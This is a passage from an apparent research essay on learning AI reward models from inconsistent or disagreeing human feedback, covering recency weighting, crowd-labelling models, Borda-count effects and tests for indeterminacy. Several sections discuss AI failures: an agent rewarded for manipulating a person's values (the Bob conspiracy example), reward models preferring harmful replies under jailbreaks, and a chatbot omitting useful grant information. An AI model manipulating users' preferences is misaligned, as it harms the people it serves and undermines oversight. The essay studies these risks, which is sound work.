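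If the B's or the A's are slips, the agent should pool all the answers, which returns it to its prior. Pooling ignores the order of the answers, so the agent would also return to its prior if the person alternated between A and B every week. But the order is evidence, and the table shows how probable each record is under three readings, relative to a fixed reward with random slips. In the change-of-mind reading, the person switches once from $H_1$ to $H_2$, and the switch is equally likely after any of the first nine weeks.

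| Reading | AAAAABBBBB | ABABABABAB |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward, random slips | 1 | 1 |
| One change of mind | about 3,200 | 4.5 |
| No settled preference, so each answer is a coin toss | 77 | 77 |

An agent that had considered all three readings would favour a change of mind for the first person and no settled preference for the second, unless it had started with strong reasons to think otherwise. (An exact tie would also produce coin tosses, so the answers can't show whether the second person finds the options equal or has no view at all.)

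**Weight recent answers.** If people's preferences drift, the agent should give old answers less influence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this for language models. They multiply each answer's contribution to the training loss by

$$\gamma^{T-t-1},$$

where $t$ is when the person gave the answer, $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The newest answer has a weight of 1, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 the method turns back into pooling. Their experiments used artificial drift, such as switching the labels from one reward model's preferences to another's. The method did better than ordinary direct preference optimisation when preferences drifted and about as well when they didn't.

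With $\gamma = 0.8$, the five recent B's have a total weight of 3.36 and the five older A's have 1.10. Using these weights in place of the counts, the odds are $e^{2(3.36-1.10)}$, or about 92 to 1, in favour of $H_2$. That seems right for a person who has changed their mind. For the person who alternates, the agent also favours $H_2$, by 2.7 to 1, but only because B came last. Discounting also limits how confident the agent can become, because the weights can't add up to more than $1/(1-\gamma) = 5$. Even if a person always answers A, the odds can't exceed about 22,000 to 1, which pooling would reach after five answers.

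**An AI can model the person as still learning their own reward.** Someone new to films may try several genres before discovering that they like thrillers. Their reward is fixed, but they don't know it yet. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves what an observer can infer from such a person's choices under two assumptions about how the person learns.

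The first assumption is only that the person's average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then do nearly as well by copying the person's last choice. The observer makes the same mistakes one step later, plus at most one bad guess at the start. But it can't learn the whole reward, because someone who always chooses thrillers may love them and hate everything else, or may like all genres equally.

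The second assumption is that the person makes Boltzmann choices based on an estimate of their reward, and that the estimate converges on the truth quickly enough. Here the observer can average over all the choices, including the early ones. With two options, it estimates the reward gap as

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{n_A}{n_B},$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the choices of each. Suppose the true gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 2, but the person chooses at random for the first ten choices. After 100 choices, the estimate will be about 0.84, and after 1,000 about 0.98. The early choices do no lasting harm, though few people will answer a thousand questions.

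Copying the last choice is an extreme form of weighting recent answers, while averaging pools all the answers. Either can be right for a person who is learning, depending on how they learn and whether the agent needs the full reward or only the best option. But in both cases the person learns by experiencing the rewards of their choices. A participant who chooses which hypothetical patient gets a kidney never sees the outcome, so there is less reason to expect their answers to converge.

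**The AI can count the answer as no evidence.** If the person has no preference about the question, their answer is equally likely under $H_1$ and $H_2$, so by Bayes' rule the odds don't change. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this is often the right way to treat feedback on language models. They call such answers non-attitudes and recommend excluding them or giving them less weight. One person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

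The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone gave the same exchange two ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, 4 as measurement failures such as careless reading, and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They distinguished non-attitudes from constructed preferences mainly by whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about, which helps explain why they classified every reversal about generic content as a non-attitude. The sample includes only people who contradicted themselves, so it can't show how common non-attitudes are in feedback generally.

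Excluding inconsistent people can have large effects. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased rather than random, but they leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. Part of the difference may arise simply because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have less room to contradict themselves.

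The kidney answers don't look like non-attitudes, since people repeated their usual answer far more often than they would by chance. A reversed answer is still evidence, though probably weak.

### Preferences made by the question

People construct some preferences while answering, and these fall between a settled preference and no preference at all. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research on this. People view a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Their preferences can also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

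One explanation, which Ghafouri and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller, is that people hold many considerations about an issue and sample whichever come to mind. Someone with three considerations for A and one for B might answer A 75% of the time. The Boltzmann model can describe this person with a $d$ of $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that it is often reasonable to treat such mixed answers as a weak preference. This treatment fails when the agent's wording determines which considerations come to mind. One annotator rated the harm of two requests for help pushing a nuclear reactor past its safety systems at 100 and 0, although the requests differed only in technical phrasing. In such cases the agent needs a response model that includes the wording, or it will learn a preference for particular phrases.

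Answering can also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preference was weak. An agent that asks the same question until the answers settle may therefore be creating the preference it reports. This isn't always bad. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) draws on consumer research in which people who reflected on trade-offs gave more stable answers, and builds reflection into the conversation used to teach the AI. Stable answers after reflection are more useful to an agent, but they don't show that the person had the preference beforehand.

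### Which self should the agent follow?

Even if the agent knows that someone has changed their mind, it still has to decide whether to follow their earlier or current wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food.

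The researchers write the person's reward as $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ is their state of mind, and let the agent's actions change $\theta$. They compare eight objectives. Two of them limit the agent's foresight or forbid it to influence the person. The other six differ in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | Argument for it | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through it | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
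| The person at the end | Judgement often improves with time | The agent can use any means to win approval |
| The person at the start | The agent gains nothing directly from changing their mind | It can lock people into views they would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | People can still develop | The agent can't help them do better than that |
| One privileged version, such as a better-informed one | It is right if the choice of version is right | Someone has to choose the version |
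| Every version the agent could bring about | None is worse off than if the agent did nothing | The agent may have to do nothing |

Scoring each event by the person's values at the time can reward manipulation, though it sounds like the most respectful option. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, so he scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a believer, and he scores each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, the agent gets the highest total score by converting him. Using Bob's initial values throughout avoids this, but an agent that first met him as a believer would keep him one.

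Following the initial self's wishes can also make someone miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An agent that serves this ambition will push him into a life he then dislikes, and keep him in it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish between changes in preference due to learning and those due to a change in values. If Alice has found out that her diet was based on bad advice, her later preference is better informed, and the agent can reasonably follow it. If her values have drifted, her later preference is no more rational than her earlier one. This is probably the most useful distinction for reversals, but the agent has to know why the person changed. The kidney studies recorded choices and response times, which don't show why someone's answer changed.

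Kanwal and Tran want AI systems to keep changes in people's preferences coherent, grounded in good information, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. Endorsement isn't enough by itself, since Bob the believer endorses his conversion. Ruling out bad changes therefore depends mostly on detecting manipulation, which requires a way to tell it from persuasion that doesn't rely on asking the person who has been persuaded.

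The statistical methods already imply a choice about which of a person's answers should count most, whether or not their designers intended one. Pooling counts old and new answers equally. Weighting recent answers more heavily favours present preferences, and Son and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats these as the most important. They also point out that future users will then get a model that reflects preferences from their past. Retraining on new answers may not fix this, because people whom the agent has already influenced may ask it to carry on.

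Carroll and colleagues find that the mathematics can't settle the matter either. If we keep every number in Bob's example but change the story, the agent's influence can seem desirable.

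## When people go on disagreeing with each other

People can disagree indefinitely even if each person is consistent. Suppose an agent asks a hundred people whether repealing regulations or funding public services would give people more liberty. Sixty choose repeal and forty choose services, and the next hundred people split the same way.

People may go on disagreeing because some of them answered carelessly. The question may be underspecified, so people who understand "liberty" differently are answering different questions. People may all understand the question the same way but have different, settled values. Or the question may have no correct answer, even for one person.

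People can disagree because their values differ, even when there is a fact about what each of them values. Suppose Anna cares about freedom from interference and Ben cares about having the means to do what he wants. An agent could learn both rewards exactly, and Anna and Ben would still disagree. The agent would then have to decide whose reward to act on, and asking more about their values wouldn't answer that. Such a disagreement is easy to confuse with the case where no fact settles what Anna herself values, in which the agent can't learn her reward exactly.

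The explanations predict different things.

| Explanation | If the same people answer again | If the question is made more precise | Pattern across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless answerers | Careless people often change their answers | The disagreement stays | The same people stray from the majority, each in their own way |
| Underspecified question | People repeat their answers if they read the question the same way | The disagreement mostly disappears | People who share a reading agree |
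| Different, settled values | People repeat their answers | The disagreement stays, and may grow | A person's other answers predict their side |
| No correct answer | Many people hesitate or change their answers | The disagreement stays | Even people who agree on related questions split |

The last row is the least certain, because people may settle such a question by habit or, as Chang suggests, by committing to an option, and then repeat their answer as reliably as someone with settled values.

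### Careless answerers

If some people are careless, the agent should trust them less, but it doesn't know who they are. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each person's reliability without an answer key. Their method works roughly like this:

1. Guess the correct answer to each question, for instance by taking the majority answer.
2. Estimate each person's reliability from how often they match the guesses.
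3. Guess the correct answers again, giving reliable people more influence.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

In the full version, each person has a separate error rate for each correct answer, which allows for someone who misses half the harmful replies but never flags a harmless one. In the simplest version, person $j$ answers a two-option question correctly with probability $p_j$, and each answer multiplies the odds in its favour by $p_j/(1-p_j)$. If someone with a reliability of 0.9 says A and two people with a reliability of 0.6 say B, the odds of A are

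$$\frac{9}{1.5 \times 1.5} = 4,$$

so the method gives A a probability of 80% although most people said B.

The method assumes that each question has one correct answer for everybody. Suppose 80% of people belong to one group and 20% to another, nobody answers by mistake, and the groups disagree on half the questions. The method takes the larger group's answers as the truth. Members of the smaller group match those answers only half the time, so the method gives them a reliability of 0.5 and ignores their answers, even on questions where both groups agree. If the groups disagreed on 80% of the questions, the method would treat an answer of A from the smaller group as evidence for B.

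Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, avoid this by giving each group its own correct answer. On each question, a person either gives their group's answer, with probability $\theta_j$, or "spams", which here covers honest mistakes as well as deliberate junk. The chance that person $j$ in group $k$ gives answer $a$ is

$$P(a) = \theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[a = T_k] + (1-\theta_j)\,\xi_j(a),$$

where $T_k$ is the group's correct answer and $\xi_j$ describes the person's habits when spamming, such as always clicking the first option. The model estimates all of these together. It can therefore tell someone who disagrees with everyone from someone who disagrees only with the other group.

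In a simulation, 150 people split 80–20 into two groups labelled 500 items, and each item received five answers. As the groups disagreed more often, the older methods got worse at finding the minority's answers, while NUTMEG still found most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of people's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes each item has only one correct answer.

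NUTMEG is still less accurate for small minorities. When the minority was 30% of people, five answers per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's answers, but when it was 10%, even fifteen answers per item didn't reach that accuracy. This is expected, because with a 10% minority, about 59% of items with five answers have none from the minority. When groups rarely disagree, NUTMEG also overestimates how often they do, so it can find a conflict where there is none.

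When real raters were grouped by gender, age, race or education, NUTMEG's labels helped a classifier predict each group's ratings of politeness, but made no significant difference for ratings of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that this was because people within the same group disagreed about offensiveness, for instance over whether an encouraging remark that contains swearing is offensive. NUTMEG treats any dissent within a group as spam, so it protects minority views only if the chosen groups separate the people who disagree.

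### Questions with more than one reading

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing a single winning reply discards others that people consider valid. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for the Federation of Malaya and 1963 for the larger country that also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge replies to 107 prompts on locally contentious topics. Each prompt had three replies, and three people each marked every reply as acceptable or not. For 79% of the prompts, at least two replies were acceptable to a majority.

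The headline result is what we would expect by chance. People accepted 65% of all replies. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted any given reply about 72% of the time, and two or more replies about 80% of the time.

Chua and colleagues also report that reply A was the single winner for 57 prompts, B for 36 and C for 14, although a majority of judges accepted each reply about equally often. With only three judges, ties are common. If ties went to the first reply listed, judges who ticked replies at random would produce about 56, 31 and 19 wins for A, B and C.

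The study shows that people often accept several replies when the format lets them, which a forced choice would hide. But people can accept several replies without disagreeing with each other. If all three judges accept all three replies, the prompt still counts towards the 79%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence of different readings, and the researchers found that some discarded replies made sense from a particular local or cultural point of view.

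Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe in general what goes wrong when an agent ignores such differences. They define hidden context as anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the person is, what instructions they received, or which sense of a word they had in mind. They prove that a Bradley–Terry model trained on pooled answers ranks options by their Borda count. The term comes from a voting rule in which a candidate scores points for every rival a voter ranks below it. Here it means the average share of answers that favour an option over each of the others.

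The reason is fairly simple. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of answers that favour $a$ over $b$, and suppose every pair comes up equally often. At the best fit, each option's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

$$\sum_{b \ne a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \ne a} p(a,b).$$

The left-hand side grows with $r(a)$, so the option with the most wins gets the highest reward.

In the liberty example, suppose 60% of people read "liberty" as freedom from interference and 40% read it in the other sense. Suppose there is also a third plan, a wasteful version of the public services plan that is worse than the original in both senses. Everyone answers without error according to their own reading.

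| Plan | Worth to the 60% | Worth to the 40% | Average worth | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal regulations | 10 | 1 | **6.4** | 60% | 0 |
| Fund services | 1 | 10 | 4.6 | **70%** | **0.31** |
| Wasteful services | 0 | 5 | 2.0 | 20% | −1.24 |

Repeal has the highest average worth and beats each of the other plans by 60 to 40, but the fitted reward puts the services plan first. This happens because everybody prefers the services plan to its wasteful version, while only 60% prefer repeal to the wasteful version. The model predicts that 58% of people would choose the services plan over repeal, but 60% chose repeal. If you remove the wasteful plan, which nobody ranks first, the fitted reward puts repeal first.

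Asking questions with only two options avoided the similar problem with red and blue buses earlier, but it doesn't help here, because the distortion comes from pooling answers from people who rank the options differently.

People can also exploit the rule. If the 60% pretend to prefer the wasteful services to the good ones, the Borda count of the good services falls to 40% and repeal wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators may therefore have an incentive to lie. The Borda result is exact only when every pair is compared equally often, so an agent that chooses its own questions may end up with a different ranking, though not necessarily a better one.

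Pooling answers does little harm when the hidden context is random noise. The researchers prove that if the noise is independent between options and has the same distribution for each, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average worth. This supports pooling answers that differ only because of random mistakes.

But when people differ in how much they care, comparisons aren't enough to find the average worth. In another of the paper's examples, a company trains a chatbot to help with university applications, and most of its customers are rich. They would rather not read about Pell Grants, American grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. Suppose the information is worth 10 to the poorest 20% of students and −1 to everyone else. The average is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so the chatbot should include it. But 80% of answers favor leaving it out,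 and that share would be the same if the information were worth only 2 to the poorest students, which would make the average negative. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average worth from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited answers.

### A reward for each person

If people have different, settled values, the agent can learn a separate reward for each of them. Training a whole reward model for every person would take far too many answers, so the usual method learns a few shared reward functions, called bases, and gives each person their own mixture:

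$$r_n(x) = \sum_k w_{nk}\, v_k(x).$$

Here $v_k$ is a basis, and $w_{nk}$ is the weight that person $n$ gives it. The agent learns the bases from many people's answers. For a new person, it only has to learn the weights. Freedman cites a 2025 result that ten comparisons can be enough for this.

In the liberty example, the two senses of the word could be the bases. If Anna's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, repeal is worth $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1 = 9.1$ to her and the services are worth 1.9. If Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, repeal is worth 2.8 to him and the services are worth 8.2. Neither person is mistaken, and a single pooled reward wouldn't describe either of them. Some versions of the method allow only positive weights, so they can't represent a person who dislikes what others want. Freedman allows negative weights.

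An agent that acts for both Anna and Ben still needs a way to choose. Freedman's system selects a "jury" of personal reward models, has each rank the AI's possible replies, and holds a vote. Someone has to choose the voting rule, whereas pooling implicitly applies the Borda count. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. Under this rule, adding a near-copy of an option doesn't change the result, which matters because language models often produce several similar replies.

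In the three-plan example, instant-runoff voting eliminates the wasteful plan, and repeal then wins by 60 to 40. Repeal would win by the same margin if the wasteful plan weren't on the ballot. But instant-runoff voting doesn't measure how strongly people care, so it would still leave out the information about Pell Grants.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, with different weights on concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The simulated people were given exact weights, but if real people lack settled values on some question, the method will still fit weights to their answers.

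### Experts who disagree on principle

Training and expertise should reduce careless answers, so studying experts is a useful test of whether carelessness explains disagreement. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. Each then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including potential harm, empathy, and whether the reply was clear about what an AI cannot do.

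The raters agreed very little. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. Values below 0.40 conventionally count as poor. The raters disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

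Carelessness doesn't explain this disagreement well. On the factor about the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4, this psychiatrist gave 163 a 2. Another measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.203 for this factor, below the zero expected by chance.

Interviews showed why the psychiatrists disagreed. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only if the reply explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The more generous one was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. More generally, one psychiatrist put avoiding harm first, another wanted replies that kept people engaged and willing to seek help, and the third emphasised cultural context.

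Jafari and colleagues conclude that the raters disagree because they have different clinical philosophies, and that the average rating represents nobody's judgement. This seems right for the factor about the AI's limits, but the rubric was also underspecified. If it had asked whether the reply said "I am an AI", all three raters could have agreed on the answer. They might still have disagreed about whether a good reply has to say so, which would be a difference in values. A more precise question would separate that difference from disagreement about what the rubric meant.

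The low scores probably also overstate the problem for an agent that asks people to compare replies. Both measures of agreement fall when one rater is consistently stricter than the others, but a strict rater and a generous one can still prefer the same reply. Someone who gives nearly everything a 2 on a factor has expressed hardly any preference on it. The study also had only three psychiatrists, one for each philosophy, so it can't show how common these views are.

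### Disagreement that survives more answers

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, studied whether people agree that one sentence follows from another. Using examples from five popular datasets, they found that disagreements very often persisted as they collected more ratings and varied how much context raters saw. Language researchers had usually treated such disagreements as noise.

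The first finding shows only that the split wasn't an accident of a small sample. In the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 2$ and a reward gap of 1, 12% of answers are wrong no matter how many people the agent asks, so more answers give a better estimate of the split but don't make it disappear.

The second finding is more useful because it is evidence against the simplest version of the underspecified-question explanation. If people disagree because they lack context, giving them more should bring them together, and it often didn't. But the remaining disagreement doesn't show that these questions have no correct answer. It might come from settled differences between people, such as how certain a conclusion must be before they say that it follows.

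Other work on the same task shows that the amount of disagreement by itself reveals little about whether a question has more than one reasonable answer. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes a set of language questions on which annotators disagreed deeply, although usually only one answer was correct. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), by contrast, describes an item on which 82 of 100 people judged that technological advancement implies advancement in electronics. The item has at least two readings, since technology can advance in other ways, but most people chose the same one.

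Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also found that the uncertainty of language models at the time didn't reflect the disagreement among people. An agent therefore can't assume that people disagree whenever it is unsure, or that they agree whenever it is confident.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

A pooled reward model gives each reply one number, so a reply that everyone finds mediocre can get the same score as one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed predicting a range of scores instead. In one version, the model gives each reply a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the chance that someone prefers A to B is

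$$P(A) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread represents differences between people or instructions, so it shouldn't shrink to zero as the agent collects more data.

They tested this on a dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and half recorded which was more harmless, with no labels to show which was which. For each model, they calculated the share of the variation in scores that differences between the replies could explain. It was 0.89 for the model trained on helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for harmlessness data alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture indicated that the data lacked information that affected people's choices.

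The agent can also use the spread to be cautious, by judging each reply by a score near the bottom of its range. The researchers tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful reply to a safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted probabilities for a set of possible scores did so 32% of the time when it used the mean score and 13% of the time when it used the bottom 1% of the range. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66% either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

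This kind of caution gives a lot of weight to whoever likes a reply least. In the Pell Grant example, suppose leaving the information out is worth zero to everyone. The cautious score for including it is −1, so the chatbot leaves it out again.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a problem with learning the spread from comparisons. As with $\beta$ and the reward scale, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves the predicted answers the same, so comparisons can't show how large the spread is in absolute terms. (The share of explained variation doesn't have this problem, because doubling everything leaves it unchanged.)

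Their solution is to add two rough quality labels for each reply, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the scores needed for each label, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the probabilities that the reply reaches them. With $z_k = \Phi^{-1}(q_k)$,

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 69% of people find a reply acceptable and 31% find it good, its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures for a second reply are 54% and 46%, its mean is also 0.5 but its standard deviation is 5. People comparing the two replies would split evenly, but the labels show that they are much more divided about the second.

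Fang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperformed other reward models on four datasets with split votes, and improved the language models trained with it. But the quality labels in these tests came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. Such labels may help training without measuring how much people disagree.

A mean and a standard deviation also can't distinguish two opposed camps from a population with every opinion in between. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model that gives a probability to each possible rating, so the distribution can have one peak for each camp. The paper also treats a wide distribution as a sign that the model is unsure. An agent would need to distinguish disagreement between people from its own uncertainty, because more answers can reduce its uncertainty but won't make the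 camps agree.

### The case for cleaning the data first

Preserving disagreement has drawbacks too. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, report that when they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant features, such as the format of the text. This is plausible because if people prefer long answers in half the data and short ones in the other half, length doesn't predict which answer they prefer, and any accidental difference between the two halves becomes more useful to the model. But the result comes from early experiments without published numbers, and the researchers left it out of the main paper because they considered it under-studied.

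Their main results are much stronger evidence for cleaning data. They collected 40 million comparisons and kept 26 million. People checked a small part, and language models extended those judgements to the rest. They discarded pairs that annotators couldn't decide on. In the large automatic stage, one of their filters kept a pair only if its label agreed with both a reward model trained on the human-checked data and at least one other automatic judge.

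In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs didn't improve on the starting model. About 290,000 filtered pairs let a model with 8 billion parameters beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. When the researchers later reversed the labels on discarded pairs and put them back, their best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of the discarded labels were probably just wrong.

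Human error was also common on questions that people could check. Annotators working without help from language models matched the verified labels on only 81% of objective comparisons. An agent would be wrong to treat the other 19% of their answers as the views of a minority with different values.

But these benchmarks mostly have one preferred answer per question, so a model can ignore a legitimate minority without lowering its score. The researchers estimate that about three quarters of the comparisons were objective and only 6% were highly controversial. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward model may not capture conflicting preferences and that their annotation rules may miss minority preferences.

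Researchers can remove errors without removing every disagreement. Ivey and colleagues describe 2024 work by Weber-Genzel and others in which annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. The researchers used those explanations to separate mistakes from valid disagreements. Someone who misread the sentence gives a reason that doesn't support their label, while someone with a different reading gives one that does. This takes more work than filtering by agreement, and it is harder to apply to values, because a checker may struggle to tell a bad reason from one they don't share.

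Liu and colleagues also tried writing down what each preference was about before training. These descriptions made the language models' labels more accurate and helped the researchers separate conflicting preferences. If one person wants a short answer and another wants a detailed one, an agent given these descriptions can learn from both.

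## Tests that tell error from indeterminacy

An agent that considers only $H_1$ and $H_2$ can't discover that a question has no correct answer. Its probabilities for the two hypotheses always add up to one, so evidence against $H_1$ counts in favour of $H_2$. Even after a five–five split, it is certain that either the happy people or the recordings are better. To conclude otherwise, it needs a third hypothesis, on which neither is better.

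### A third hypothesis

Call this hypothesis $H_0$, and suppose that under it people pick A or B with equal probability. As before, $\beta$ is 2 and the reward gap under $H_1$ and $H_2$ is 1, so people pick the better option 88% of the time. The chance of getting $k$ A's in ten independent answers is

$$P(k \mid H_1) = \binom{10}{k}\,0.88^k\,0.12^{10-k}, \qquad P(k \mid H_0) = \binom{10}{k}\,0.5^{10},$$

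and the formula for $H_2$ is the one for $H_1$ with 0.88 and 0.12 swapped.

A five–five split has a probability of 0.3% under $H_1$ or $H_2$ and 25% under $H_0$. Even an agent that gave $H_0$ a prior of only 1% should now take it seriously:

$$P(H_0 \mid \text{five–five}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.246}{0.01 \times 0.246 + 0.99 \times 0.0032} \approx 0.44.$$

The third hypothesis also changes what the agent concludes from a less even record. After seven A's and three B's, an agent that started with equal priors on only $H_1$ and $H_2$ is over 99.9% sure of $H_1$. An agent that started with equal priors on all three hypotheses gives $H_0$ about 58% and $H_1$ about 42%, because a tossed coin is slightly more likely to produce this record than someone who is right 88% of the time.

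The agent has to ask the same person the same question more than once to tell error from indeterminacy. Suppose all three hypotheses start at one third and the person answers A. That answer has probability 0.88 and 0.12 under the other two hypotheses and 0.5 under $H_0$. Because 0.5 is the average of the other two, $H_0$ stays at one third. After a second answer, $H_0$ falls to 24% if both answers were A and rises to 54% if they differ. The agent therefore can't tell from a dataset with one answer per question which questions lack a correct answer, however large the dataset is, unless it can use answers to related questions. Asking ten people once each isn't a substitute, since they may split evenly because their values differ.

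$H_0$ also needs its own response model. Someone with no preference might always click the left-hand picture, or repeat their last answer from memory, and the agent would see ten identical answers. The agent can reduce this risk by swapping the positions and hiding the repeated question among others, as in the kidney study.

Even then, a split that favours $H_0$ has several possible explanations. The person may be answering everything at random, may find A and B exactly equal, may be unable to compare them, or may not notice a small difference between them. The agent has to ask other questions to tell these explanations apart. In the table, the control question has an obvious answer, with a reward gap of 3, and A+ is a version of A with a reward higher by 1. The entries give the chance that a person who has to choose picks A, the obvious answer or A+, depending on the question.

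| Explanation | A or B? | Control question | A+ or A? | A+ or B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random answering | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Exact equality | 50% | 99.8% | 88% | 88% |
| Incomparability | 50% | 99.8% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference too small to notice | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The last row ignores noise and assumes that people notice differences of 3 but not of 1. The row for incomparability assumes that people pick at random when they can't compare.

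### Control questions

Someone who answers at random has a $\beta$ of zero on every question, while someone with no view on one question can still answer others well. The agent can tell them apart by mixing in a few questions with obvious answers, such as whether ten happy people are better than ten miserable ones. A random answerer gets five of these right one time in 32, and an attentive person about 99% of the time. If the agent started out thinking the two equally likely, five correct answers make it 97% sure that the person is paying attention.

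The kidney participants would pass this kind of test, since their answers were about 99% stable on obvious pairs and 86% stable on controversial ones. *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) provides similar evidence from choices between money lotteries, which 308 people in the UK and Germany could postpone at a small expected cost. In some menus one lottery dominated the others, in the clearest case by giving at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. People rarely postponed, and when they did it was mainly because no lottery dominated or the lotteries were complicated. Someone who postponed at random would have done so as often on the easy menus as on the hard ones.

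Control questions can't rule out that people answer easy questions carefully and give up on hard ones. Someone who gets tired reading two long descriptions and clicks the nearer button will still pass a control question that takes two seconds. A better control would be as long as the real question but have an obvious answer.

### Improving one option slightly

The last two columns of the table contain what philosophers call the small-improvement argument. If A and B are exactly equal, any improvement to A makes it better than B. So if A+ is better than A but not better than B, A and B aren't equal.

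In the liberty example, A is the plan to repeal regulations and B is the plan to fund public services. The agent would improve A slightly, check that people prefer the improved version to the original, and then ask them to choose between the improved version and B. Suppose one person answers this question twenty times and picks the improved plan eleven times. The expected number is about eighteen if A and B are exactly equal and ten if they are incomparable. A result of eleven is about 790 times as likely if they are incomparable as if they are equal.

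Messerli and Reuter carried out the first empirical study of such cases and found that a significant majority of people violate transitivity in them. (Under transitivity, someone who finds B equal to both A and A+ must find A and A+ equal too.) These violations count against exact equality but don't establish incomparability. They also report that people did not regard the options in some hard cases as incomparable. Messerli and Reuter think rough equality, or parity of the kind Chang describes, fits their results better.

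A noticeability threshold can produce the same pattern. Luce's coffee drinker violates transitivity without finding any two cups hard to compare. The "A+ or A?" question is meant to detect this, because someone who can't notice the improvement shouldn't prefer A+ to A either. But people are probably better at comparing two versions of the same plan than two quite different plans. They might see at once that A+ beats A and still miss an equally large difference between A+ and B.

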